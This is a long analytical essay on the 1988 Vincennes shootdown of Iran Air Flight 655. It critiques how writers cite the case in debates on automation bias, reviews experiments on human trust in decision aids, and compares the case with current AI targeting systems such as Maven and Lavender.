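Aegis is now easier to change. The Navy updated Aegis combat software at sea in 2024, according to *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, which adds that such updates make quick and reliable testing more important. A crew that wanted an altitude indicator today might not have to wait for a new generation of ships, but the Navy would still need to test the indicator with operators under realistic stress. GAO found such testing lacking in 1988.

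## How the case is used in arguments about AI targeting

Several writers on autonomous weapons have described Flight 655 as a case of people who would not overrule a machine. Singer gave this version in *In the Loop* (2009), an essay for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Almost the same words appear in *Robots at War* (Wilson Quarterly, 2009), an excerpt from Singer's book on military robots, *Wired for War*.

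### Trusting the computer too much

In this account, the airliner was flying steadily and sending a civil signal, but Aegis displayed it with an icon that made it look like an F-14, and hence an assumed enemy. The crew had "hard data" showing that it was not a fighter but trusted the computer more. None of the 18 sailors and officers in the command crew would challenge the machine, and they authorized it to fire. Singer concludes that the people in the loop had only a veto, which they were unwilling to use against a computer they considered superior.

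The US Department of Defense report gives a different order of events. An operator entered "unknown, assumed enemy" as the aircraft crossed the coast, and another typed the F-14 label about three minutes later. The hostile label came from a standing order rather than from the F-14 label, and that order required little judgment. According to Crist's endorsement, the task force's directives told ships to give this identity to "all" tracks that originated in Iran. Crist said he would have that guidance corrected. Around the time of the launch, an Iranian C-130 transport plane took off from Bandar Abbas, and an operator on the Vincennes labeled it an assumed enemy too.

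The recorded course, speed, altitude and transponder code were the computer's data, so the contrast between the computer and the hard data also fails. Those data did not rule out a fighter. Fogarty noted that Iranian F-14s flew at about 250 knots while climbing to their patrol stations and at 350 to 400 knots on patrol. The airliner flew at similar speeds, so an officer could not have distinguished it from an F-14 by speed alone.

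Singer is right that Aegis was in the mode that left the most control to people. His essay lists four modes, ranging from "semi-automatic" to "casualty". In casualty mode, the system does whatever it calculates will best protect the ship. The log of button presses is consistent with semi-automatic mode. Before the missile system supervisor gave the final authorization, he asked the ship's air-warfare coordinator to confirm the order aloud. One of the ship's close-in guns, which are a last defense against missiles, was in automatic mode, but with "hold fire" on.

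A veto is the power to stop something that would otherwise happen. The airliner would have been unharmed if the Vincennes's crew had done nothing. The one clear veto that morning came when Rogers refused an officer's request to fire at 20 miles.

Singer writes in the Wilson Quarterly that the crew could fire without asking senior officers because the Navy trusted an Aegis ship more than other ships. But the crew did ask Rear Admiral Less, and the rules that let captains act in self-defense covered American commanders in the Gulf generally. Less agreed partly because of his confidence in Aegis, which supports Singer's point that the Navy trusted the system, but not his claim that this trust gave the crew more authority to fire.

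A stronger argument for automation bias, which Singer does not make, comes from the first minutes of the engagement. The identification supervisor got the Mode II code from a separate unit for querying transponders. Aegis's main computer matched each reply it received to a track, but it did not always match readings on the separate unit, so the supervisor had to judge for himself which aircraft had sent the code.

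The crew believed one electronic reading, which had probably come from another aircraft, and overlooked the main computer's more reliable record. This looks something like automation bias, since the crew gave too much weight to a brief signal on a display, but the computer had made no judgment for them to defer to.

Other writers make a stronger claim. An article on AI and nuclear risk from the Stanley Center, an American peace and security organization, states that Aegis "incorrectly identified" the airliner as a fighter. It adds that the crew missed the mistake, partly because of a complex interface, and trusted the system too much to challenge it. The point about the interface is fair, but Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so it did not give the crew a mistaken identification to challenge.

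A more careful Australian Army article on air-defense accidents rejects any single cause for the shootdown and lists the level of automation set on Aegis as one of several factors. Even that claim is hard to support for the launch itself, which depended on people at every step. It is more plausible if it means that the setting left the crew so much to do by hand.

### Rejecting a correct computer

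*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the shootdown as an instance of harm from "a bias against the automation". According to the report, Aegis worked correctly and identified the aircraft as an ascending civilian plane, while the crew reported a descending military plane.

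They are right about the climb and what the crew reported, but the Mode III code that Aegis recorded did not identify the aircraft as civilian. Fogarty called Mode III the least reliable code for deciding whether to fire, because any aircraft can send one. Crowe added that an attacker might use Mode III as camouflage or send no code, as Iranian F-4s had done when they threatened American forces on 18 April. He also gave little weight to the air corridor, since such corridors covered more than half of the Gulf.

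A sailor who read his display correctly would therefore have seen a climbing aircraft of unknown type. He would have had good reason to suspect an airliner, as one officer did, but he would have had to infer this himself.

A table by Kahn and colleagues describes how an Aegis user evaluates a track and assigns it an identity, such as friend, unknown or hostile. Aegis can also assign these identities by rule, but "civilian airliner" is not among the examples.

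Fogarty's summary states that the aircraft was on a normal commercial flight profile, in its assigned airway, sending code 6760 and climbing throughout. The investigators reached this conclusion weeks later, using information from the ship's tapes, the USS Sides and intelligence reports, when they already knew that the plane was an airliner. A hurried reader could easily mistake it for Aegis's assessment on the morning of 3 July.

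### The Army and the Navy

The CSET report compares the Vincennes shootdown with the Army's use of its Patriot missile system. Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system have similar automatic functions, but Kahn and colleagues argue that the two services taught people to use them differently. The Army preferred to run Patriot automatically and trained its operators with rote drills. In 2003, Patriot crews in Iraq shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. Kahn and colleagues say the Navy favored human decisions. In 1988, the Vincennes crew overlooked correct information from Aegis.

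The comparison is useful because it treats trust in a machine as something an organization can teach, but its evidence about the Navy is thin. That evidence is mainly passages from a 1991 Navy training manual and the number of sailors who help identify a track. The manual was published three years after the shootdown, so it cannot show what the crew of the Vincennes had learned, and the Navy may have written parts of it with the shootdown in mind.

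One of the quoted passages also supports a different conclusion. It warns that the IFF equipment may be faulty and advises getting as many aircraft as possible to look at the contact. If time is short and no correct reply arrives, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". The passage teaches sailors to doubt the equipment, and more doubt about the Mode II reading would have helped on 3 July. But it then replaces their judgment with a fixed rule that favors treating a silent or unclear contact as hostile.

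GW's admission that he reacted to people and not to data is the best evidence for the idea of a bias towards people. But Crist wrote that GW had done so "despite all of his training". If Crist was right, GW went against what the Navy had taught him, which is nearly the opposite of the CSET argument.

Singer also disagrees with Kahn and colleagues about how the two accidents relate. Singer describes the 2003 Patriot shootdowns as "much the same scenario" as Flight 655, with machine judgment prevailing in both. Kahn and colleagues treat them as opposites. Ding's *Machine Failing* also groups the two, but as products of poor software development. Whether the Vincennes resembles the Patriot cases depends on which part of the story a writer emphasizes.

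### From overlooked to rejected

Kahn returned to the case with Horowitz and Samotin in *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), which uses the Vincennes as its example of algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner, "but the crew rejected this output" and substituted a wrong judgment under extreme stress. They cite the CSET report for this.

Kahn and colleagues use the Vincennes case to argue that algorithm aversion can do as much harm as automation bias, which they think policy has concentrated on. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls for training to reduce the risk of automation bias. A draft text from UN talks on autonomous weapons in May 2025 contains a similar measure. Their worry is reasonable, because an operator who has learned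 only to distrust a machine may ignore it when it is right.

Flight 655 is a poor example of that worry because Aegis gave the crew no recommendation to reject. It displayed the aircraft's altitude, which several men stopped reading or misread, but it did not indicate whether the aircraft was an airliner or whether to fire. Neither GW nor Rogers chose the spoken reports over the computer's altitude after comparing the two. If the tactical information coordinator mistook range for altitude, he was still trying to report what his display showed.

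The wording has changed in the retelling. The CSET report says that the crew "did not seem to recognize" the information, which is close to what happened, although the report elsewhere refers to bias against automation. The 2026 paper says that the crew rejected the information. It also leaves out that Aegis recorded the aircraft climbing, and it repeats the incorrect claim that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian.

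| Account | What the computer did | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Defense, 1988 | Recorded a climb and a Mode III code | Reported a descent and a Mode II code |
| Singer, 2009 | Showed an icon resembling an F-14 | Trusted the computer |
| Stanley Center | Identified the plane as a fighter | Trusted the computer too much |
| Kahn and colleagues, 2024 | Identified a civilian plane, ascending | Seemed not to recognize this |
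| Kahn and colleagues, 2026 | Identified a civilian airliner | Rejected this |

The CSET report cites *The Human-Machine Team Failed Vincennes* (Tingle, 2018), an article in *Proceedings*. Tingle opens by asking why advanced technology and experienced people made a fatal mistake together, a broader question than whether the crew rejected its computer. A 2019 Chinese translation gives the death toll as 256 instead of 290, though the error may be the translator's.

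The Stanley Center's version resembles Singer's, but that does not prove one came from the other. Singer's account is easier to trace because it appeared in a book, a magazine and a think tank's essay within a short time. A reader who read all three might think three researchers had checked the story.

None of this affects the main findings of the 2026 paper, which come from an experiment with West Point cadets. The CSET report also qualifies its reading in an endnote that is closer to the investigation's findings than the sentence it is attached to. The endnote refers to Navy research that blamed the Aegis interface and other biases, such as confirmation bias.

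An older version of the "correct computer" reading is even closer to what happened. *Moths to the Flame*, a book about computers and society, introduces the Vincennes by observing that the computer is often right but "its displays are badly designed", so officers misread it in combat. This explanation fits the coordinator well, but it fits Rogers and GW less well because they were mostly listening to people when they should have been reading the displays.

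### "Might not have engaged"

Fogarty wrote in his opinions that Rogers "might not have engaged" the aircraft if he had used the data from his command computer as his "sole source" of tactical information. This seems to be the strongest support for relying on the machine. Someone arguing for more automation could quote it as an official finding that the computer would have done better than the captain.

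Fogarty's list of the main reasons for Rogers's decision makes it possible to see what the computer's data would have changed.

| Reason for firing | What the computer's data showed | Effect on the case for firing |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft was sending a military code | Only Mode III code 6760 | Much weaker |
| It was descending | A steady climb | Much weaker |
| It had turned into an attack position | An almost unchanged course | Weaker |
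| It was on a constant bearing | A slowly changing bearing | Slightly weaker |
| It was speeding up and getting closer | The same | None |
| It had taken off from Bandar Abbas | The same | None |
| It had not answered warnings | Nothing, since this came from the radio | None |
| Intelligence had warned of an attack | Nothing, since this came from messages | None |

The first four reasons would have been weaker or would not have applied at all, but the last four were true, so Fogarty was right to say "might."

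The climb alone would not have ruled the aircraft out as a threat either. Fogarty thought ships were unlikely to treat an aircraft above 25,000 feet as a threat, and he recommended that airliners climb that high over land before crossing the Gulf. Flight 655 was at about half that altitude, which Crowe considered consistent with either a hostile or a commercial aircraft.

The condition in Fogarty's sentence is also unrealistic if taken literally. A captain who relied only on the computer would not have known that the aircraft had ignored the warnings or that intelligence reports predicted an attack, and any navy would want him to consider both. Fogarty more likely meant to stress how much the spoken reports differed from the recorded data, because another of his opinions lists the two conflicts that mattered, over the Mode II code and the altitude.

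Fogarty imagined Rogers making the decision with better information, not Aegis making it. The natural remedy is to put the correct altitude and transponder code where the captain will see them. None of Fogarty's published recommendations on Aegis equipment would have the computer identify aircraft or decide when to fire.

Whether an automatic system would have fired depends on the rule it was given. Kahn and colleagues describe an Aegis setting in which the system fires at any threat that meets set conditions unless a person stops it. In a hypothetical case where the conditions were an "assumed enemy" identity and a closing range of less than 20 miles, the computer would have fired about a minute and a half before Rogers did, because a sailor had already given the airliner that identity. If the rule had also required a descent or a Mode II code, the computer would not have fired.

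In the invented example, the radar, altitude and transponder code are all correct, but the airliner is still shot down because of a wrong label that a person typed under a general order. An automatic system would not have made the coordinator's mistake about altitude, but it would have had no basis for rejecting the label.

### Control emptied from around the operators

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of air-defense systems, international security scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that decades of automation have gradually reduced what operators can meaningfully decide. A person still approves the shot, but the system has set the pace and shaped the information, which the person may be unable to understand or check in time. On this view, whether a crew has a real chance to question the computer's output matters more than whether it trusts the computer.

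Fogarty wrote in 1988 that the Navy's weapons "can reach further and often react more quickly than sensors can evaluate". A ship's crew could therefore destroy an aircraft that was too far away for them to identify.

The standing order had also settled much of the question in advance. Crowe thought that as long as the aircraft remained a possible "hostile", Rogers had to treat it as he would an F-14. He wrote that Rogers had every right to connect the aircraft with the gunfight "until proved otherwise", and that no such proof came. The airliner's crew could hardly have provided it, because they did not know that anyone suspected them.

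The crew also had few ways to confirm the aircraft's identity. Fogarty found that American ships lacked up-to-date information on airline schedules, routes and transponder codes. They carried too few civil-band radios to easily monitor the distress frequency and talk to air traffic controllers at the same time. A controller at Bandar Abbas could probably have identified Flight 655 quickly.

These examples support the claim that Rogers's control was weaker than it looked, but they do less to show that automation was the cause. Officers ashore wrote the standing order, and the shortage of radios and flight information was a failure of preparation. Time was short mostly because the airfield was only 47 miles away when the aircraft took off. Crowe argued that Aegis's long-range radar gave its operators more time than they would otherwise have had.

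The crew of the Vincennes were also actively operating the system rather than passively supervising it, and a tool that took over some of their jobs might have left GW enough attention to read the altitude. Bode and Watts's broader claim is about a trend across many systems, and one shootdown in 1988, early in the life of Aegis, cannot show whether that trend exists.

Their approach does show the constraints Rogers was under, which Singer and the two papers Kahn co-authored leave aside. Whether the crew trusted its computer too much or too little, Rogers had less than four minutes, the plane was labelled as presumed hostile, and he had no practical way to ask who was flying it.

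### A person in the loop

Many proposals for military AI rely on keeping a person "in the loop", so that no weapon fires without human approval. Kahn and colleagues conclude from their cases that this "cannot prevent all accidents or errors". The Vincennes case supports their conclusion whether or not the crew trusted the computer, because people decided to fire and carried out the decision.

The best-known example on the other side of the debate is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who was on duty in 1983 when a satellite warning system reported American missiles. Scharre (2018), in *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons, recounts how Petrov trusted his intuition and told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm. Scharre credits a human in the loop with saving humanity from a possible nuclear war, and adds that a machine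 in Petrov's place would have done whatever it was programmed to do.

Petrov and Rogers both received reports of an attack that was not happening. Petrov doubted a machine that was wrong, whereas Rogers received false reports from people he trusted while the machine's figures were right. A rule that operators should follow their instincts would have worked for Petrov, but instinct was part of the problem on the Vincennes. Requiring them to follow the instruments instead would have helped Rogers but might have been disastrous in Petrov's case.

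The two cases cannot show how often a person improves on a machine, because people remember both for their outcomes. The Vincennes case also does not show that the person should be removed, because nobody can rerun the same seven minutes with an automatic system, and the result would depend on that system's rules. The record does support the narrower argument that human approval adds little protection unless the person approving has some information from a source other than whoever is recommending the attack. Less had no such information. Rogers had it available on a console, but he was using the console for something else.

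## Experiments on people and their decision aids

After the shootdown, the US Navy set up a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) to study decisions like the one Rogers had faced. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, a TADMUS paper by Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), cites both the Vincennes and the USS Stark, whose captain held his fire against an aircraft that then attacked. A display or training course that only made officers slower to shoot could have prevented another mistaken shootdown, but it might have left a ship undefended against an attack like the one on the Stark.

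### Experienced officers with standard displays

Hutchins and colleagues first measured how well officers performed with standard displays. They tested twelve active-duty naval officers, in six pairs of a captain and a tactical action officer, in a laboratory that imitated an Aegis cruiser's combat information center. Every pair worked through four scenarios of about 25 minutes, with 11 to 14 contacts that needed attention and many more in the background. The researchers transcribed what the teams said and counted "tactically significant" errors, meaning those that could cause deaths or serious political embarrassment.

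The pairs averaged 14 such errors, apparently per scenario, and carried out only about half of the actions the rules of engagement required. Most of the errors were omissions, such as failing to warn an aircraft or taking no defensive action when it came close enough to launch a weapon. In 24 runs, the pairs wrongly engaged an aircraft only twice. Both aircraft were Mirage fighters, and the researchers counted the engagements as errors because the officers had skipped a step, such as issuing a warning, before firing.

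Some of the other mistakes resemble those suspected on the Vincennes. In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) attribute several to the limits of short-term memory. Officers mixed up similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033. They misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and confused one aircraft's past behavior with another's. Some also kept their first judgment of a threat throughout a scenario, whatever they learned later.

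This is the closest experimental evidence for the explanations of the altitude error. Trained officers confused climbs with descents in a laboratory, without the stress of combat, which makes an ordinary memory failure on the Vincennes more plausible. But Morrison and colleagues do not report how often this happened, or whether the mistakes usually made an aircraft look more dangerous, as they should have if expectation was the cause.

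The experiment also tested the wrong people for this purpose. Navy personnel working for the researchers played the identification supervisor and the tactical information coordinator, so Hutchins and colleagues counted errors by the officers who received reports. On the Vincennes, the false report that the aircraft was descending probably began with one of the men giving reports.

### The prototype display

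The TADMUS team then built a display to reduce the load on memory. Hutchins and colleagues explain why one altitude reading is often not enough. Officers generally treat an aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and one below 10,000 feet as more of a threat, but many aircraft fly between those heights. In that middle range, an officer learns more from whether the aircraft is climbing or descending. Flight 655 was at just under 13,000 feet when the ship fired its first missile.

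The designers also drew on Klein's idea that experts recognize familiar situations. Researchers had analyzed 14 real incidents involving Aegis crews and found that officers made about 87% of their assessments by matching what they saw to a known pattern. For the rest, they built a story to explain evidence that did not fit together. The prototype had some parts for quick recognition and others for slower reasoning.

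Its main parts, as Morrison and colleagues describe them, were:

- A track profile, which plotted an aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship and replayed its past movements whenever an officer selected it. The plot also showed the reach of the aircraft's weapons and the ship's own.
- A track summary with an arrow showing whether altitude was rising, steady or falling.
- A "basis for assessment", which listed the evidence for and against the current view of an aircraft, what was still unknown, and what an officer had to assume in order to accept that view.
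- A list of the most urgent tracks, and a chart of the actions that the ship's orders required for each one.

Such a display would have shown Flight 655 as a line sloping steadily upwards. The evidence panel could have listed the climb and the civil transponder code as counting against the F-14 label. The designers said they wanted to support decisions without automating them, but the prototype assessed each track as a threat, a non-threat or unknown. It therefore gave more advice than the displays on the Vincennes had.

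Eight expert teams tried an earlier version in the simulator. Each ran two scenarios with the prototype beside the standard displays and two with the standard displays alone, which gave 16 runs of each kind. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favor either condition. At set times, they asked the captain and tactical action officer which tracks mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts.

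| Measure | Result with the prototype |
|---|---|
| Critical contacts named early and midway through a scenario | More |
| Critical contacts named late in a scenario | About the same |
| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | More |
| Warnings, and aiming a fire-control radar at a contact | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of sensor data | Fewer |
| Share of clarifying talk about speed, altitude or identity | Smaller |

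The drop in talk about speed and altitude is the most relevant to Flight 655 because it suggests that officers were reading these figures themselves, whereas Rogers and GW had relied on hearing them. The officers rated the prototype's usefulness at almost 6 out of 7, and observers who checked every minute found them looking at it in about two-thirds of the checks.

The improvement in officers' actions was in defending against real threats, which would have mattered more on the Stark than on the Vincennes. Morrison and colleagues do not report how many harmless aircraft officers engaged when they had the prototype and when they did not. After using it, officers thought the evidence list would help them avoid shooting at friendly or neutral aircraft, but this was only their opinion.

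A trial of this size was unlikely to detect such a benefit. If crews wrongly engage an aircraft in one run out of twelve, as in the first experiment, 16 runs will produce one or two cases. Researchers would need more than 500 runs with the display and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate.

Morrison and colleagues also could not tell which part of the prototype had helped, because they lacked the resources to test the parts separately. The trial supports Crowe's general request for better displays, but it does not show what his "ascending" or "descending" indicator would have achieved alone. It also reveals little about automation bias. Some officers asked for a way to override the prototype's threat assessments, so they presumably disagreed with a few of them, but the paper does not report how often the assessments were wrong or what officers did when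 they were.

### Training teams to anticipate one another

Other TADMUS researchers tried to improve teamwork. *Team Coordination as a Model for Multi-Agent Interaction Training* (Serfaty, 1996) reports an experiment with sixty military officers in five-person teams. The training taught them to change how they coordinated as the work became harder. People can ask for information and wait for an answer in quiet periods, but under pressure they do better if they anticipate what a colleague needs and pass it on unasked. Serfaty found that trained teams performed better, especially under high stress, and that their communication changed dramatically.

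Green (1994), in *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance*, analyzed the part of this experiment run at the Naval Postgraduate School with six teams of five students. Two teams were controls, two received the training, and two received the training plus a routine in which the tactical action officer regularly summarized the situation. Each team ran one low-stress and one high-stress scenario before the training session and two more afterwards.

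Green also concluded that training helped, but found no conclusive effect of stress on performance. With two teams in each group, the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The "high stress" scenarios may also not have been very stressful, which would make them a poor imitation of a ship under fire. Green had taken part in the experiment as a student, and other students helped to rate the teams, so the raters were less detached than outside experts would have been.

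The summaries could have helped aboard the Vincennes. Once the tactical action officer had described the situation, team members were supposed to speak up only about information that differed from the description. If an officer had announced "F-14, descending" on 3 July, everyone whose console showed the aircraft's altitude would have had a specific reason to object.

But a leader's summary can also spread a mistake. Sailors who have just heard a confident account may stop looking for anything that contradicts it, and their silence then seems like agreement. The accounts by Serfaty and Green do not describe a test in which the leader's summary was deliberately false, so the experiment cannot show which effect would be stronger. The researchers also left the captain's post on the teams empty.

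For the program's last experiment, the Navy planned to combine the display with training. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith, 1999), written while the work was under way, describes the design. Eight six-person teams would receive both, and eight control teams neither. This time participants would fill the posts of captain, identification supervisor and tactical information coordinator, so researchers could trace an error from the console where it started to the person who decides.

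The full TADMUS training would have taken about twelve and a half hours. Johnston and colleagues cut it to five and a half, including sessions in which teams replayed their own scenarios and discussed their mistakes. They planned to measure whether teams identified and dealt with aircraft correctly and on time, how well members supported one another, and how heavy the workload felt. Because the same eight teams would receive both the display and the training, any improvement could have come from either. Five other teams had used the display without the training in 1998, but mainly to refine the procedure.

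### Advice about a picture of an aircraft

More recent researchers have studied the narrower question of whether people change their answers after an algorithm gives advice. Much of the older work on automation bias came from aviation. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, argued in a 2004 paper on time-critical decision aids that high levels of automation are unwise where conditions keep changing, because no aid is perfectly reliable there. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites that paper among earlier work that was limited in its setting or sample, or did not cover AI.

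Their own survey covered 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents decided whether a pictured military aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to decide.

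In most of those rounds, a supposed team member offered advice after the respondent had answered, and the respondent could then keep or change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing and training or was still being tested and trained, and whether its advice was right or wrong. In about one round in nine, respondents received no advice and could not change their answer.

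Respondents changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. This figure understates the influence of the advice, because respondents had no reason to change when the adviser agreed with them. There were only two possible answers and the advice was right half the time, so the adviser would have disagreed in about half of the rounds. Respondents may therefore have changed their answers in as many as 46% of disagreements.

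Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most. They combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one score. According to their statistical model, people with the lowest score changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people in the middle and 16% for those at the top. They compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject are overconfident about it.

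The curve shows how much people relied on the AI rather than how biased they were, because it counts changes to the right answer as well as changes to the wrong one. It is least certain at the highest scores, which few respondents had. Only 25 of roughly 9,000 people answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly.

### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, and published the results in 2026. They had invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course and offered a little extra credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

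The main analysis used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which respondents could check the answer against the visible parts of the aircraft. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of 516 trials, compared with 9.0% of 1,592 trials for the public sample.

Both figures are low partly because the AI was right in about half of those trials, so nobody could make this mistake in them. A second analysis covered only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, attitudes to AI, AI background and practice scores. The rates were then 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). These intervals do not overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

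Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. Cadets were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the practice aircraft compared with the public's 52%, which is barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores should remove some of this effect, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

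The samples differed in other ways too. The cadets were mostly men at an American academy, whereas the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets also took the test three years later, after AI chatbots had become widely known. They may have tried harder, since identifying military aircraft is closer to their future work.

Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-judged trust. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had been told, but in this experiment the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. An officer who trusts a targeting aid because of its test record is also relying on a poor guide to its accuracy if the tests were unrealistic.

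### How the researchers counted aversion

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's. They conclude that both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. The 2026 paper uses the Vincennes as its example of aversion, and these results seem to show that such aversion is common.

The figure depends on what counts as following advice. Kahn and colleagues counted respondents as following the AI only if they switched to its answer. They scored respondents as averse if they kept a different answer after correct advice. But respondents whose first answer was correct and matched the AI's had no reason to switch.

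The paper describes a filter that kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer, but the published counts suggest that these percentages also include trials in which the AI agreed. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, for a total of 1,180 trials, and received AI advice in about 44% of them, or about 519. The analysis includes 516 trials. Removing those in which the AI agreed would have left about half as many.

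The practice scores allow a rough estimate of how many trials could have involved real disagreement with correct advice.

| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice in the easier rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Trials in which the advice was right (about half) | 258 | 796 |
| Practice answers that were right | 77% | 52% |
| Right advice after a wrong first answer (estimate) | 59 | 382 |
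| Trials scored as aversion | 229 | 718 |

On this estimate, the AI agreed with the cadets in about 170 of their 229 "aversion" trials. The timed rounds were harder than the practice, so the cadets may have made more mistakes in them. But even if they had only guessed, their first answer would have been wrong in about 129 of the 258 trials with correct advice, far fewer than 229. The same is true of the public sample. The 45% figure therefore does not measure how often people reject good advice, and it does not support the claim that aversion is more common than automation bias.

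Even someone who really disagrees with correct advice may not distrust the AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer. Suppose a cadet is right 77% of the time and correctly believes that the AI is right 70% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, only the cadet will be right in 23.1% of cases (0.77 × 0.30) and only the AI in 16.1% (0.23 × 0.70), so the cadet will be right in 59% of their disagreements. Keeping the first answer is then the better policy, even though the AI will sometimes be right. Researchers could measure distrust more directly by asking respondents how reliable they think the AI is before and after each piece of advice.

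The problem does not affect the finding about wrong advice in the same way, because a respondent had to change an answer to make that mistake.

### Testing a false report

Few experiments test modern decision aids on teams of serving personnel. *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Tradeoffs in Human-Autonomy Teams* describes one in which 28 military personnel completed ten simulated combat missions, alternately with and without an autonomous aid. The aid signalled when to switch tasks and let them share out the work flexibly. They balanced performance and workload better with the aid than without it. That result is more relevant to GW's workload than to whether people trust a machine's judgment about a target.

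Surveys of military opinion provide some indirect evidence. Kahn and colleagues cite work by Paul Lushenko, including a 2025 experiment in the US military, as showing that some military groups trust AI in principle but are cautious about how it should be used and overseen. An officer who expresses this caution on a questionnaire may still accept a recommendation when there are only seconds to decide.

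The picture tests also leave out the chain of spoken reports that Rogers depended on. Respondents see the aircraft themselves and receive one piece of advice about it. They work alone, so they have no shared belief to resist and can't mistake other people's agreement for evidence, and an error leads to nothing worse than a wrong survey answer.

Both surveys also left out errors of omission. People could reconsider an answer only after receiving advice, so the researchers could not see whether anyone would overlook a problem because an aid had not flagged it. GW made an error of omission when he failed to check the altitude, although no aid had given him false reassurance. The early TADMUS experiment did record omissions, which were the most common kind of error, but its officers had no AI adviser.

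Researchers could test the central failure on the Vincennes with a six-person team like the ones Johnston and colleagues planned to use. An actor at the tactical information coordinator's console would report that a climbing aircraft was descending. In some runs a second actor would repeat the report, and in some the captain's screen would show an altitude trend. The researchers would record whether anyone corrected the report before the captain decided, and how long the correction took. They could not reproduce the fear of being killed, but every run would show whether the team had caught the error, so they would not need to wait for a rare wrongful shot.

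## Comparison with present AI targeting systems

The people in the picture tests received one piece of advice about one aircraft. Military software now produces lists of thousands of targets, and the United States relied on such software when it and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek article (O'Connor, 2026), reports that their forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. On the first morning, a missile also hit an elementary school in Minab, in the same province as Bandar Abbas.

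### How Maven builds a list

The Maven Smart System, a planning platform from the software company Palantir, presents surveillance, logistics and intelligence data to commanders on a dashboard. During the planning for Iran, it suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). The platform has incorporated Claude, a language model from Anthropic, since late 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. A commander can ask the combined system for one kind of target, such as radar stations or missile batteries. After a strike, it can process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

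Besides Maven, targets come from a Defense Intelligence Agency database of thousands of potential enemy locations, each with an agency responsible for keeping its file current. People have to approve every target, whether or not software suggested it. Legal advisers review each nomination, and a commander, usually of three-star rank, signs off. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign, said in March that humans would always decide what to shoot and when.

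Even so, Maven has a larger role than Aegis, which left identification to the crew. When Maven suggests a building as a target, it has already classified the building or passed on someone else's classification.

### Lavender and the 20 seconds

Israel used a different kind of system in Gaza, called Lavender, which rated people instead of places. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, after interviewing six Israeli intelligence officers. Lavender used surveillance records to score Gaza residents by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and the officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants.

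Some officers told Abraham that they spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Intelligence staff had earlier checked a sample of several hundred names and found the software right about 90% of the time. After that, the officers said, the army no longer required them to examine why the software had chosen a person.

If the 90% accuracy rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong. Checking the target's sex would have caught few of these errors, because any man the software had wrongly marked would pass. The appeal of a short check is the time it saves. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could check the whole list in about 206 hours, compared with 9,250 hours at 15 minutes per name.

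The Israeli military rejected this account. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces could attack, and that military rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

Part of the dispute may be about which stage of review the 20-second figure describes, since an officer could take a brief final look at a name that colleagues had studied for hours. But Abraham's sources said that for junior suspects, checking the target's sex was the only review, which directly contradicts the military's account unless officers were ignoring its rules. The sources were anonymous, and the military released no log of review times with its denial. The figure is therefore testimony from some officers about one period of the war, not a measured average.

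### What is known about Minab

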